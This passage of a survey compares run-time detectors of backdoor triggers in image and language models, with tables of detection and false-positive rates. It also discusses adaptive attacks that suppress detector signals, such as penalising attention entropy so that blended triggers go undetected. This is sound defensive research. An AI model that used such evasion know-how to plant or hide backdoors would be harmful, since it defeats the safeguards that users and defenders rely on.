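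MISA's low final false-positive rates come from the pasting test. Averaged over all the backdoored models for each data set, the SVM alone had a false-positive rate of 70% to 72%. Adding the pasting test lowered this to between 0.5% and 27% and reduced the detection rate by less than 8 percentage points.

On 23 traffic-sign models, the researchers removed the SVM and ran the pasting test on every image. The detection rate was 99.4% and the false-positive rate was 19.1%, compared with 97.8% and 12.7% for the full method. A filter that randomly exempted 30% of clean images from the pasting test would have reduced the false-positive rate to about 13.4%. The SVM did slightly better and, unlike a random filter, let nearly all triggered images through to the test. The SVM is useful, but the full method's performance is much stronger evidence that attributions can locate a trigger than that attribution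 maps are a good feature space for a one-class detector.

### Which triggers appear at which layer

The next table gives the final results for different triggers, with attributions either to the input pixels or to intermediate layers.

| Trigger | Detection rate, input | Detection rate, intermediate | FPR, input | FPR, intermediate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-by-3 patch | 93.6% | 99.4% | 2.9% | 12.1% |
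| 5-by-5 patch | 85.1% | 96.9% | 2.4% | 12.7% |
| 8-by-8 patch | 74.3% | 94.0% | 2.2% | 13.1% |
| Patch in the centre | 68.1% | 89.1% | 2.9% | 13.7% |
| Scattered pixels | 67.8% | 97.6% | 1.6% | 13.4% |
| Noise | 85.4% | 89.3% | 5.3% | 21.6% |
| Instagram filter | 0.3% | 94.0% | 0.6% | 15.4% |
| Smooth trigger | 0.0% | 98.8% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| None (clean model) | – | – | 2.8% | 14.7% |

Pixel attributions work best for small patches away from the centre. A central patch overlaps the object, where clean images also have high attributions. Larger patches are harder to extract in full, and part of a trigger may not change enough labels to pass the pasting test.

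The extraction rule also prevents MISA from extracting more than 20% of the pixels, however large the trigger, because at most one fifth of any set of numbers can be two or more standard deviations above the mean. An 8-by-8 patch fits easily within this limit, but a filter or smooth trigger that affects the whole image does not. A filter also changes existing colours, so even its most important pixels may have no effect when pasted into another picture. Noise covers the whole image too, but MISA still caught 85% of noise triggers, perhaps because the models relied on a minority of the noisy pixels.

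A hidden layer may represent an image-filter trigger by a few strongly active features, which MISA can extract and paste like a patch. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, similarly concludes that explanation-based detection works well when a trigger leaves a spatial or statistical footprint. Computing attributions at hidden layers as well as at the pixels exposes more of these footprints.

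Using intermediate layers instead of pixel attributions raised the false-positive rate on clean models from 2.8% to 14.7%. Ordinary class features are a likely cause. Pasting in a few hidden values that strongly represent "shirt" could make a model classify many other garments as shirts, even without a backdoor.

The choice of layer also matters a great deal. On 23 traffic-sign models, layer 12 gave a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-positive rate of 16.0%. Layer 1 gave a detection rate of 94.2% and a false-positive rate of 39.1%, while layer 20 gave a detection rate of only 0.2%. Raising ν did not improve the results for layer 20. Judging by the published architecture, layer 12 is convolutional and layer 20 is the fully connected layer just before the output. At layer 20, the trigger may activate much the same features as a genuine example of the target label.

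A defender without triggered images can measure each layer's false-positive rate but not its detection rate. A defender who chose the layer with the fewest false positives would pick layer 20, which had none but detected almost nothing. Using every layer avoids this mistake, but MISA's published algorithm flags an image if any layer does, so its false-positive rate must be at least as high as the worst layer's. The reported rate for 23 traffic-sign models is 12.7%, well below layer 1's 39.1%. If these are the same models, the researchers must have used only some of the layers, and they give no rule for choosing them from clean data.

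Computing the attributions is slow. Overall, MISA took about 91 times as long as an ordinary prediction, with an average per image of 93 milliseconds on digits, 213 on traffic signs and 290 on CIFAR-10. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 3 metres in 213 milliseconds. The delay depends on the hardware and grows with the size of the network.

### Finding the trigger in the image

Two earlier defences, SentiNet and Februus, use Grad-CAM to find a region that may contain a trigger. According to Kiourti and colleagues, SentiNet examines the input's attribution map for localised triggers. According to Abbasi and colleagues, Februus removes the suspect region and fills the hole with plausible content before classifying the image. This can neutralise a patch without determining whether the image is triggered, but it cannot undo a filter applied to the whole image.

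Kiourti and colleagues compared MISA with a version that used Grad-CAM and no SVM, on one traffic-sign model with a square trigger. The Grad-CAM version had a detection rate of 70.7% and a false-positive rate of 4.3%, compared with 100% and 1.2% for MISA. Removing the SVM hardly affected the detection rate in their other experiment, so Grad-CAM's coarse maps probably caused most of the drop in detection. They also found that the cutoff Februus applies to its map could select clean features and miss the main part of the trigger.

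If many triggered images are available, averaging can compensate for imprecise maps. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *AntidoteRT*, first group misclassified images that produce similar values in the last hidden layer. They average the Grad-CAM++ maps (a refinement of Grad-CAM) within each group and subtract the average map for correctly classified images:

difference = average map for misclassified images − average map for correctly classified images.

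The method first rescales both averages to sum to 1. A fixed patch leaves a large positive value at its location, while features that matter in ordinary images mostly cancel out. The method then blanks out the highest-scoring pixels in new suspect inputs. But it needs some triggered images with their correct labels, which a one-class detector does not have. A trigger whose position varies between images would also blur the average.

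Attribution maps for clean images can also reveal a backdoor in the model. Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava (2019), in *NeuronInspect*, compute maps for every possible label and look for a label whose maps are concentrated in a small area, smooth, and nearly the same for every image. On digit images, their anomaly index was 1.8 for a clean model and between 3.6 and 6.7 for backdoored ones, with an alarm threshold of 2. The method identifies the backdoor's target label without needing any triggered images, but it does not identify which inputs carry the trigger.

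Backdoors offer an unusual chance to test attribution methods, because researchers know which pixels caused the output. Yang and colleagues built the BackX benchmark on this principle and used it to compare nine methods, including the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM. They ranked the pixels of a triggered image by attribution, replaced the highest-ranked ones with pixels from the clean copy, and checked whether the model still gave the target label. They also measured trigger recall, the share of the trigger's pixels that ranked near the top.

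Methods based on gradients or integration generally outperformed Grad-CAM and a related method on visible triggers. Gradient methods did best on CIFAR-10 and integration methods on traffic signs, but integration methods were more consistent across data sets. Combining Grad-CAM with pixel-level gradients improved it considerably. These results support the use of fine-grained maps in MISA, although the benchmark did not include DeepSHAP, the method used in MISA's experiments.

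Small choices in computing the maps also mattered. Gradient methods consistently worked better when Yang and colleagues ignored the sign of each attribution. Both gradient and integration methods located triggers better when they explained the model's raw score for a label instead of its probability. These choices are as much a part of the feature space as the attribution method, and a defender has to make them before seeing any trigger.

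More visible triggers were not easier to locate. Yang and colleagues suggest that a network can learn an obvious trigger without adjusting its weights very precisely, so its attributions are less sharply concentrated. The poisoning rate also made little difference to how easily triggers could be located. Kiourti and colleagues found that more poisoning could raise the trigger's attributions in some models, but higher values do not necessarily change which pixels rank highest.

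BackX measures whether a method can find a trigger that is known to be present. A run-time detector has the harder task of deciding whether the most important region of an image is suspicious, since every clean image has a most important region too. A detector may also locate a trigger correctly but misjudge its extent. *IDEA* (2026) describes a detector for AI agents that operate software by looking at screenshots. When it correctly raised an alarm for a pop-up trigger, the centre of the region it identified was inside the trigger 99.3% of the time, but the region never closely matched the trigger's extent. Such a region can show an operator where to look, but may not be accurate enough for a pasting test.

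### Attention and word-level attribution

A vision transformer's attention weights provide another kind of map, with almost no computation beyond the ordinary prediction. The network divides an image into patches and processes them with several attention heads per layer, each of which gives every patch a weight. The weights show which patches a head draws information from, but not how much that information changed the output, so they are not strictly attributions.

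Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DetectViT*, found that triggers disturb these weights in two ways. A conspicuous patch makes nearly all heads concentrate on the same place, while a faint blended trigger affects some heads much more than others. Their detector computes one score for each effect. The first is the average cosine similarity between the heads' weights in a layer. The second is the variance, across heads, of the entropy

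H = −Σᵢ aᵢ · log aᵢ,

where aᵢ is the share of a head's attention that goes to patch i. Entropy is low if the head focuses on a few patches and high if it spreads its attention widely. For each score, the detector takes the maximum over all layers.

The method detected 90.8% to 100% of triggered images in four attacks, with false-positive rates of 0.2% to 5.9%. The similarity score alone worked well for three patch attacks but detected none of the blended triggers in the fourth. The entropy score detected 96% of those blended triggers. Summing attention over all heads would have discarded the differences between heads that both scores depend on.

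The detector needs only 64 to 128 clean images to set its thresholds, and they can come from an unrelated data set. Each threshold is three standard deviations above the mean score. If the scores were Gaussian, each threshold would give a false-positive rate of about 0.13%, but the actual rates were often much higher. With 64 food photographs as the calibration set, the rate reached 20.3% for one attack. A defender who has clean images from the intended application would do better to use them.

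For text, an attribution map scores tokens (words or parts of words) instead of pixels. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a backdoored model's prediction depends mainly on "brilliant" in a clean review. When the trigger word "entirely" appears, that word receives the highest attribution instead.

Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, turned this shift into a detector by combining attention with gradients. The score of a token is

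(attention received − average attention) · (gradient size / average gradient size),

and the score of a text is the highest score of any of its tokens. If a text exceeds a threshold set on clean data, the defence changes a character or two in the suspicious token and classifies the text again. It reduced the attack success rate to 9% or less in 26 of 27 combinations of model, data set and attack. In the remaining one, the rate was 20%.

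Das and colleagues report attack success and clean accuracy but no detection or false-positive rates. For two of the three models, they set the threshold at the 95th percentile of clean scores, which implies a false-positive rate of about 5%. For the third, they used the 65th percentile, which implies about 35%. Clean accuracy can remain high despite that many false alarms, because altering one word often leaves the prediction unchanged. Their triggers were mostly short, rare words such as "cf" and "mb", which would have little influence on a clean model. Undue influence is harder to notice when the trigger is a word that normally carries meaning.

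Other recent methods measure influence directly or use attribution only after an alarm. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) masks input tokens and flags a text if one of them has too much control over the output. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) describes a detector that uses hidden states. In one test it flagged all 500 triggered prompts, with a false-positive rate of 2.6%, and attribution then identified the trigger word in 499 of them. *Patcher* (2026) starts from a reported harmful response and uses gradients to find the responsible tokens. In the last two methods, attribution explains an alarm raised by other means, so a misleading map would not cause a missed attack.

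Keenan and colleagues use the word "attribution" differently, crediting a prediction to trusted examples instead of to parts of the input.

### Can an attacker produce a normal map?

An attacker who knows about MISA could train the model to keep the trigger's attributions low. Kiourti and colleagues consider this unlikely to work because the attacker would need control over training, and computing attributions at every step would slow training drastically. They also argue that a trigger must work whatever the rest of the image contains, which makes unusual attributions unavoidable, and that the pasting test would still catch a successful attack at some layer. They did not test these arguments and left adaptive attacks to future work.

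The practical obstacles for attackers offer little reassurance. Attackers who supply finished models already control training, and they may be willing to wait. The paper also suggests that attributions are hard to penalise because Integrated Gradients, approximated by a sum, is not differentiable. But a finite sum of gradients is usually differentiable, and standard software can compute its derivative.

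The argument that a trigger must work on any image fails for Nguyen and Tran's input-specific triggers, which work only on the images they were made for. Even if MISA extracted such a pattern perfectly, pasting it into 100 other images would leave most of their labels unchanged. The varying patches in MISA's experiments don't test this, because each works on every image. The pasting test might still succeed at a hidden layer if all the patterns activate the same internal features, but Kiourti and colleagues did not try this.

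The closest direct evidence comes from attention maps. Huang, Li and colleagues trained backdoors with a penalty on both of their detector's scores. For one patch attack, the penalty left the detection rate at 100% and cut the model's clean accuracy from 83% to 41%. For another patch attack, the detection rate fell to 0.3%, but attack success also fell, from nearly 100% to 15%. They conclude that an attacker cannot suppress the signals without destroying the attack.

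The result for the blended trigger is less favourable. Penalising only the entropy score reduced the detection rate from 96% to zero and barely changed the quality of the model's captions on clean images. The attack success rate fell from 99% to 35%, so about a third of attempts still succeeded undetected.

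## Hidden activations

A network computes hidden activations every time it makes a prediction, so using them for detection adds little computation, whereas attribution maps require more. Both depend on the suspect model as well as the image. The main difficulty is that a network has many layers, and a trigger that stands out in one can be invisible in the next.

### Why triggered images can stand out inside the network

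Suppose the traffic-sign network of Gu and colleagues receives a stop sign with a yellow square on it. In simplified terms, the first layers respond to edges and colours, and the square changes only a few of these responses. The middle layers combine edges and colours into features such as the eight-sided outline, the lettering and the square. The last layers weigh these features, and because the network has learned to prioritise the square, it outputs "speed limit". Just before the output, the activations may closely resemble those of a genuine speed-limit sign.

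The best layer to use is therefore likely to be one that encodes the image's content but where the trigger has not yet overridden it. Even there, the activations may resemble those of an ordinary stop sign, with a few extra active features. The anomaly is the combination of stop-sign activations with the prediction "speed limit". A detector that compares each input with clean images of all labels could miss this, so many detectors compare it only with clean images of the predicted label.

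Ordinary classification errors can produce a similar mismatch. If the network misclassifies a blurred stop sign as a speed-limit sign, its middle layers may still contain stop-sign features. A detector of this kind is therefore likely to flag some of these errors too.

Tajalli and colleagues found almost no relation between how much a trigger changes an image's pixels and how well the hidden features separate triggered images from clean ones. Training on poisoned images makes the network amplify even a faint trigger until it changes the label, but does not determine the layer at which this happens. Detectability therefore depends on the network and its training as well as on the trigger.

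### Early methods that needed the poisoned training set

The first methods to use hidden activations removed poisoned examples from training sets. Activation clustering takes all training examples with a given label, records their activations in the last hidden layer, and sorts them into two groups. If the label is the attacker's target, one group should contain the genuine examples and the other the poisoned ones. A silhouette score measures how cleanly the groups separate, which indicates whether the split is real.

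Spectral signatures replace the clustering with a single direction. For each label, the method subtracts the mean activation vector μ and finds the unit vector u along which the activations vary most. It then scores each training example by

((z − μ) · u)²

and removes the examples with the highest scores. This works if the poisoned examples are responsible for the direction of greatest variance. Suppose an attacker poisons 5% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. About 2,500 poisoned images join the 5,000 genuine ones under the target label and make up a third of the total. If the trigger shifts activations by 5 standard deviations in some direction, the mixture has an additional variance of (1/3) · (2/3) · 25, or about 5.6, in that direction, compared with an ordinary variance of 1.

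A defender with only clean images can't find the direction this way, because the extra variance comes from poisoned examples. The direction of greatest variance in a clean set reflects ordinary differences between images. A run-time detector instead has to learn the normal range of the activations and flag inputs whose activations fall outside it.

SCAn, a later method, tests whether the activations for a label fit two Gaussian groups better than one. It can check inputs as they arrive, but Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, point out that it needs roughly 50 triggered images before it becomes reliable. By then, an attacker would have got past a face-recognition lock dozens of times.

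### Finding the layer with the largest difference

Most activation-based defences use the layer just before the fully connected ones. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, tested whether this is the right choice. For every layer l, they averaged the activations of clean images with the target label to get a centroid c. They then measured how closely an image's activations a point in the same direction, using the cosine similarity

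s(x) = (a · c) / (‖a‖ · ‖c‖).

The researchers tested six attacks on CIFAR-10 photographs and German traffic signs, with two network architectures for each data set. In the second half of the network, clean images of the target label began to approach the centroid first. The gap between them and the triggered images widened until the trigger took effect and the triggered images moved towards the centroid too. The gap was largest at what they call the critical layer, which was often not the layer that earlier defences had used.

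Their detector estimates the position of this layer from clean images alone:

1. For each label, compute the centroid at every layer in the second half of the network.
2. At each of these layers, average the cosine similarity between the clean images of that label and their centroid.
3. Find the layer where this average rises most from the layer before. This is the layer of interest, the one that contributes most to assigning clean images to their label.
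4. For each clean image, add up the similarities at the layer of interest and the two layers before it.
5. Flag a new input if its own sum is more than 2.5 standard deviations below the mean for the label that the model predicts.

Suppose the average similarities at layers 5 to 10 are 0.60, 0.62, 0.66, 0.85, 0.93 and 0.99. The largest rise is 0.19, between layers 7 and 8, so the detector uses layers 6, 7 and 8. It includes layers 6 and 7 because the gap tends to be largest at or shortly before the point where clean images settle into their class.

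The table gives the detection rate followed by the false-positive rate. The clean set was 10% of the test images, which is 100 per label for CIFAR-10 and an average of about 29 per label for traffic signs.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 99.4% / 1.4% | 99.99% / 6.2% |
| Blended noise | 100% / 1.6% | 100% / 6.7% |
| Patch with clean-label poisoning | 100% / 1.2% | 100% / 6.0% |
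| Warping | 91.0% / 1.5% | 100% / 6.5% |
| Faint input-specific trigger | 99.0% / 1.2% | 100% / 5.4% |
| Visible input-specific trigger | 99.1% / 1.3% | 100% / 4.7% |

Much of this performance depends on the choice of layer. For the patch on traffic signs, the same detector caught only 1.3% of triggered images when it used the layer before the fully connected ones. When Jebreel and colleagues applied two older methods to the layer of interest, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 96.3% for activation clustering and from 46.1% to 86.2% for SCAn. Neither method's false-positive rate rose. The activations therefore contained evidence of the trigger, but the older methods had been using the wrong layer.

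On CIFAR-10, the researchers also ran their detector on one layer at a time. The tenth layer of this network outputs the class scores.

| Layer used | Warping detected | Visible input-specific trigger detected |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0% | 78.7% |
| 7 | 68.8% | 88.8% |
| 8 | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| 9 | 59.8% | 99.1% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Three layers chosen by the rule | 91.0% | 99.1% |

The usable range of layers was narrow for warping and much wider for the input-specific trigger. The false-positive rate was at most 2.3% at every layer, including those that detected nothing, so it could not be used to identify which layers worked.

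The direction of the activations was more informative than the distance between them. For the visible input-specific trigger, Jebreel and colleagues replaced cosine similarity with Euclidean distance and set the threshold at 2 standard deviations. The detection rate fell from 99.8% to 70.8%, and the false-positive rate rose from 3.9% to 4.7%. Cosine similarity ignores the overall strength of the activations, which can vary between clean images for harmless reasons such as contrast.

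The false-positive rate averaged 1.3% on CIFAR-10 and 5.9% on traffic signs. With a threshold 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, it would be only 0.6% if the summed similarities were Gaussian and their mean and standard deviation were known exactly. One likely cause of the excess is that the detector uses the same clean images to compute the centroid and to set the threshold. Each image pulls the centroid slightly towards itself and so looks more typical than a new image would. The effect is stronger with 29 images than with 100.

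Ordinary misclassifications were a smaller problem. The CIFAR-10 network with the patch backdoor misclassified about 8.6% of clean images, but the detector flagged only 1.4% of all clean images, so it passed most of the misclassified ones. This is presumably because an image that the network confuses with another class already has some features of that class, whereas a triggered image need not have any.

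These results are limited because the researchers tested the detector on the same six attacks they had used to work out their rule, and on two of the same four combinations of data set and architecture. They also chose the threshold of 2.5 because it gave a good balance on both of those combinations. The rule runs without triggered images, but the researchers used many of them to design it. For warped traffic signs, the largest gap was outside the three chosen layers. The detector still caught all of those images, which suggests that it can tolerate a small error in the choice of layers.

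### Correlations between features

Input-specific triggers are hard to detect by looking for a shift in the average activations. A fixed patch adds the same pattern to every triggered image, so the activations tend to shift in a common direction. A trigger that differs from image to image can spread its effect over many features. Ma and colleagues found that the activations of clean and triggered images overlapped heavily under such an attack. When activation clustering was used to identify the target labels of traffic-sign models, its F1 score, which combines detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 92.5% to 11.1%.

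Their detector, Beatrix, examines which features are active together. A convolutional layer has n channels, each of which responds to one kind of pattern and produces a value at each of m positions in the image. Writing these values as an n-by-m matrix v, Beatrix computes the Gram matrix

G = v vᵀ, so that Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ vᵢₖ · vⱼₖ.

The entry Gᵢⱼ is large if channels i and j are strongly active at the same positions. Suppose a layer has two channels and two positions. In a clean image, both channels have values (1, 0). In a triggered image, the first channel has values (1, 0) and the second has values (0, 1). Each channel has the same average in both images, so a detector that averages over positions can't distinguish them. But G₁₂ is 1 for the clean image and 0 for the triggered one.

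Summing over positions also discards the location of a pattern, so the Gram matrix hardly changes if a patch moves from one corner to another.

Beatrix adds higher-order versions,

Gᵖ = (vᵖ (vᵖ)ᵀ)^(1/p),

where vᵖ raises each activation to the power p and the outer exponent applies to each entry of the result. Higher orders give more weight to the strongest activations. If two channels have products of 1 and 3 at two positions, the first-order entry is 4, while the fourth-order entry is (1 + 81)^(1/4), or about 3.01, almost entirely due to the larger product. The researchers found that performance levelled off at about the fourth order. In a layer with only one position, all orders give the same number for non-negative activations, so the higher orders are useful only where the network still has a spatial grid.

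The resulting feature vector is very long. A Gram matrix is symmetric, so a layer with 512 channels has 131,328 distinct entries, and four orders give 525,312. No defender could estimate a covariance matrix for these from a small clean set. Beatrix instead treats each entry separately. For each label, it computes the median of the entry over clean images and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from that median. The normal range is

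median − 10 · MAD to median + 10 · MAD.

Each entry outside this range contributes its distance from the nearest limit, divided by that limit, and entries inside the range contribute zero. The anomaly score is the average over all entries. This rule keeps ordinary variation in half a million features from obscuring the trigger, as it would if the detector summed squared deviations.

To set the threshold, Beatrix repeatedly withholds some of the clean images, computes the normal ranges from the rest, and scores the withheld ones, so that no clean image is scored against ranges it helped determine. The defender then picks a percentile of these scores as the threshold.

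Ma and colleagues gave their detector, Beatrix, 30 clean images per label and tested it on Nguyen and Tran's input-specific triggers, with half of the test images triggered. It detected 99.8% of triggered traffic signs and 99.0% of triggered CIFAR-10 images. The published precision implies false-positive rates of about 0.2% for traffic signs and 4.8% for CIFAR-10. On the same attack, SentiNet detected none of the triggered images and STRIP detected less than a quarter. On a second attack, which hides a different faint pattern in each ImageNet photograph, Beatrix detected 98.5% of triggered images with a false-positive rate of about 1%.

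Results for other triggers were good but less uniform. At a false-positive rate of 5%, Beatrix detected 99.99% of traffic signs with a faint reflection blended in. It detected 89.9% of warped CIFAR-10 images and 92.1% of images from a composite attack, in which an aeroplane and a car appearing together make the model classify the image as a bird. Jebreel and colleagues' detector had a 91.0% detection rate for warping at a lower false-positive rate of 1.5%, but each group trained its own backdoored models and the clean sets differed in size.

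Replacing Beatrix's medians with means and variances lowered the detection rate for input-specific triggers on CIFAR-10 only from 99.0% to 95.0%, but raised the implied false-positive rate from 4.8% to about 25%. In the models tested, about 60% of features did not follow a Gaussian distribution. Medians also help if the clean set is contaminated. Beatrix could still identify the target label when 5 of the 30 supposedly clean images for a label carried triggers.

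Computing and scoring the Gram matrices took about 35 microseconds per image on a GPU, compared with 40 milliseconds for STRIP. But the defender still has to pick a layer, because the method is defined for any layer and Ma and colleagues offer no rule for choosing one. Their experiments on the method's settings vary the order of the Gram matrix, the number of clean images and the statistics.

### Following an input through the network

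TED (topological evolution dynamics) avoids picking one layer by recording how an input's position changes from layer to layer. At each layer, it ranks clean reference images by their distance from the new input and records the rank of the nearest one that has the predicted label. These ranks, one per layer, form the feature vector. An outlier detector fitted to feature vectors from clean images then classifies the new vector as normal or abnormal.

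In an invented example, a genuine speed-limit sign might have ranks of 40, 12, 3, 1 and 1 at five successive layers. Its early activations reflect colour and lighting, so other kinds of sign may be closer at first, but speed-limit signs soon become its nearest neighbours. A stop sign with a trigger might have ranks of 40, 150, 300, 90 and 1, because it first moves towards other stop signs and joins the speed-limit signs only at the last layer. Jebreel and colleagues observed the same late change in their averages.

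Using ranks instead of distances keeps layers with large activations from dominating the result, since multiplying all activations in a layer by 100 changes every distance but no rank. However, ranks depend on the reference images. With only a few images per label, the nearest one may be far down the list even for a clean input. An unusual but harmless image can also take an odd path through the layers.

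### Reducing activations to their size

Fu, Veldanda and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Backdoors in Neural Networks Using Novel Feature-Based Anomaly Detection*, relied mainly on the magnitude of the feature vector, which cosine similarity ignores. They reduced each vector to three measures of magnitude: the sum of the absolute values, the Euclidean length and the largest absolute value. They then fitted a local outlier factor detector for each label and flagged an input only if every detector classed it as an outlier. In the traffic-sign network whose layers they list, the feature vector has the same number of dimensions as the last hidden layer.

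Such a summary discards direction. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) score the same on all three measures, even if the first feature represents digits and the second a yellow square. The detector also compares an input with every label, so a stop sign that the model classifies as a speed-limit sign passes if it looks like a normal stop sign.

The researchers therefore added a second check. They trained a new classifier on the same features, using only clean images and their correct labels, and flagged any input that it and the suspect model labeled differently. The new classifier was not trained to associate a yellow square with "speed limit", so it may give the correct label even though the features come from the backdoored network. The table shows how often each check missed triggered images in six of the eleven models.

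| Trigger | Missed by size check | Missed by second classifier | Missed by both | Combined false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel pattern on digits | 100% | 10.4% | 10.4% | 3.1% |
| White box on traffic signs | 99.9% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| Moving square on traffic signs | 0.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| Gotham photo filter on traffic signs | 98.1% | 80.8% | 78.9% | 4.4% |
| Box and circle together on CIFAR-10 | 0.1% | 94.3% | 0.1% | 9.0% |
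| Sunglasses on faces | 100% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 11.6% |

The size check missed at least 94% of triggered images in seven of the eleven models. An existing Mahalanobis detector failed to run on the three traffic-sign models, but on the other eight it missed at most 18%, with false-positive rates of 8% to 14%. The size check had missed nearly all triggered images on five of those eight. The networks therefore contained useful evidence that the size check discarded by reducing the features to three numbers.

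The size check worked on the models that respond to two shapes together, but the second classifier failed. In those models the trigger had probably changed the features so much that even a classifier trained on clean images assigned them the target label, but the activations were still unusual in size. Only the photo filter evaded both checks. When the researchers added random noise to the clean images and retrained both parts, the filter's attack success rate fell from 69.6% to 7.8%. A defender can do this without triggered images, although it reduced clean accuracy by several points on CIFAR-10 and faces.

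This approach also needs more clean data than Beatrix because it trains a classifier. The clean sets had between about 5,000 and 25,000 images. Halving these sets raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 20.7% for the white box, and from almost zero to 37.6% for the box and circle. The face classifier had only nine clean images per person and made many mistakes of its own, which explains why the false-positive rate was highest there.

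### General out-of-distribution detectors

In later work, Fu and colleagues applied a general out-of-distribution detector, the overlap index, to features extracted by backdoored models. They do not name the layer. The detector combines the distance from the clean mean with the length of the feature vector. It divides the feature space into 100 concentric shells around the origin and computes

confidence = 1 − ‖z − μ‖ / 2R − maxⱼ [(R − rⱼ) / 2R] · |gⱼ(z) − pⱼ|.

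Here R is the length of the longest vector, and rⱼ is the length of the longest vector in shell j. The function gⱼ(z) is 1 if z lies in shell j and 0 otherwise, and pⱼ is the share of clean vectors in that shell. Low confidence means that the input is far from the mean, has an unusual length, or both. The method needs no covariance matrix, which is useful because the researchers allowed only ten clean images per label.

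The table gives detection rates at a 5% false-positive rate for eight of the twelve attacks. On the other four, which used visible patterns on digits and CIFAR-10 images, the overlap index detected at least 96.5% of backdoored inputs.

| Trigger | Overlap index | Mahalanobis | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, each label changed to the next | 83.1% | 50.8% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10, warping | 37.9% | 20.4% | 0.1% |
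| Traffic signs, warping | 100% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Traffic signs, photo filter | 85.4% | failed | 7.3% |
| Traffic signs, moving square | 99.99% | failed | 54.0% |
| Faces, sunglasses | 73.4% | 71.6% | 83.0% |
| Faces, lipstick | 96.6% | 90.9% | 90.1% |
| ImageNet, invisible input-specific | 100% | 0.5% | 7.0% |

The overlap index caught every warped traffic sign but only 38% of warped CIFAR-10 images, whereas Beatrix and the layer-wise detector each caught about 90% of warped CIFAR-10 images. The models differ between papers, so these results do not prove that the choice of features caused the differences. But they are consistent with the single-layer results above, in which moving by two layers reduced the detection rate for warping from 98% to zero.

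The published AUROC of 85.4% for the moving square is probably a copying error. It is incompatible with the detection rate of 99.99% at a 5% false-positive rate, and 85.4% is also the detection rate listed for the photo filter.

The overlap index also depends on where the origin lies. Fu and colleagues observed that it became less effective when they shifted the clean data and the outliers to the origin. Shifting every vector by the same amount changes the vectors' lengths but not the distances between them, and the method uses both.

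In a separate analysis, the researchers compared clean images with altered versions in pixel space, in a hidden layer and at the output. The two groups differed most in pixel space for digits and faces, and in the hidden layer for traffic signs and ImageNet. Their measure of this difference could in principle guide the choice of feature space, but computing it requires examples of the altered images.

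AROS, Mirzaei and Mathis's detector, illustrates how a feature space built for another purpose could hinder a defender. It starts with a classifier trained on clean images and on versions with small perturbations designed to mislead it. Removing the last layer leaves an embedding that changes little when the image changes slightly. AROS fits a Gaussian to each class in this embedding and draws artificial outliers from the low-density regions. It then trains another network to separate these outliers from clean data and to push both groups towards stable points, so that small disturbances decay.

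This works well for detecting changes of class under attack. With CIFAR-10 as normal data and CIFAR-100 as outliers, the AUROC was 88.2% without an attack and 80.1% when an attacker could change every brightness value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Without the adversarial training, the AUROC under attack was 56.7%. But an embedding designed to ignore changes of 8 steps would probably also ignore the trigger hidden in the least significant bits, which changes brightness values by at most one step.

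### Choosing a layer without a triggered example

The last hidden layer is the most common choice by convention, but the results above give little reason to trust it. Some backdoors are easy to detect there, but others have already made the triggered image's activations resemble those of the target class. Similarly, MISA's attributions worked well at a convolutional layer but failed almost completely at the layer just before the output.

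As MISA also showed, false-positive rates don't indicate which layer to use. Jebreel and colleagues' rule is better founded because it uses clean images to find the point in the network where the predicted label becomes fixed. The rule depends on the trigger taking effect at about that point or later. It could leave out the layers needed to detect an attack that acts much earlier, or whose effect is visible only in the first half of the network.

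Using several layers reduces the risk of relying on a poor one. For warped CIFAR-10 images, the sum over three layers detected 91.0%, compared with 98.1% for the best single layer. The layer of interest alone detected 38 percentage points less than the best layer.

How the defender combines the layers affects how much clean data the detector needs. Suppose a network has ten layers and the defender wants a false-positive rate of at most 1%. If an alarm at any layer flags the input, each layer's threshold can allow only 0.1% false positives to guarantee the 1% limit, and conformal calibration then requires at least 999 held-out images. If the defender combines the layers into one score, such as a sum or maximum, and calibrates only that score, 99 images are enough. The layers must be on a common scale before they are combined, which cosine similarities and ranks provide, unlike raw distances.

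A defender with more data and computing power could also repeat the layer-wise analysis by planting a few known backdoors in a model of the same architecture and checking at which layers they become visible. This would show whether the clean-data rule works for that architecture. Applying the result to the suspect model would still be a guess, because its attacker may have used a different trigger or training method.

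## Responses to changes in the input or the weights

A defender can also change the input or the weights and record how the output changes. The result depends on which change the defender picks, because a trigger that keeps working under one change may fail under another.

### Blending the input with clean images

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, superimposed 100 clean images on each input, one at a time, and ran the model on all 100 blends. The score is the average entropy of the predictions,

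H = −(1/N) · Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ · log₂ yₙᵢ,

where N is the number of blends and yₙᵢ is the probability that the model gives to label i for blend n. Low entropy raises an alarm. In one of their examples, the input is a handwritten 8 and the trigger is a small square that makes the model output "7". Blending a clean 8 with other digits gives confusing images, and the predictions vary. With the square in the corner, the model outputs "7" for every blend.

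The formula measures how unsure the model is about each blend, not whether the labels agree between blends. If the model confidently labelled four blends of a clean image "5", "3", "0" and "7", the entropy would be zero, the same as for a triggered image. STRIP therefore works only if the model is unsure about clean blends. The trigger must also work on any image, even when another image partly covers the trigger.

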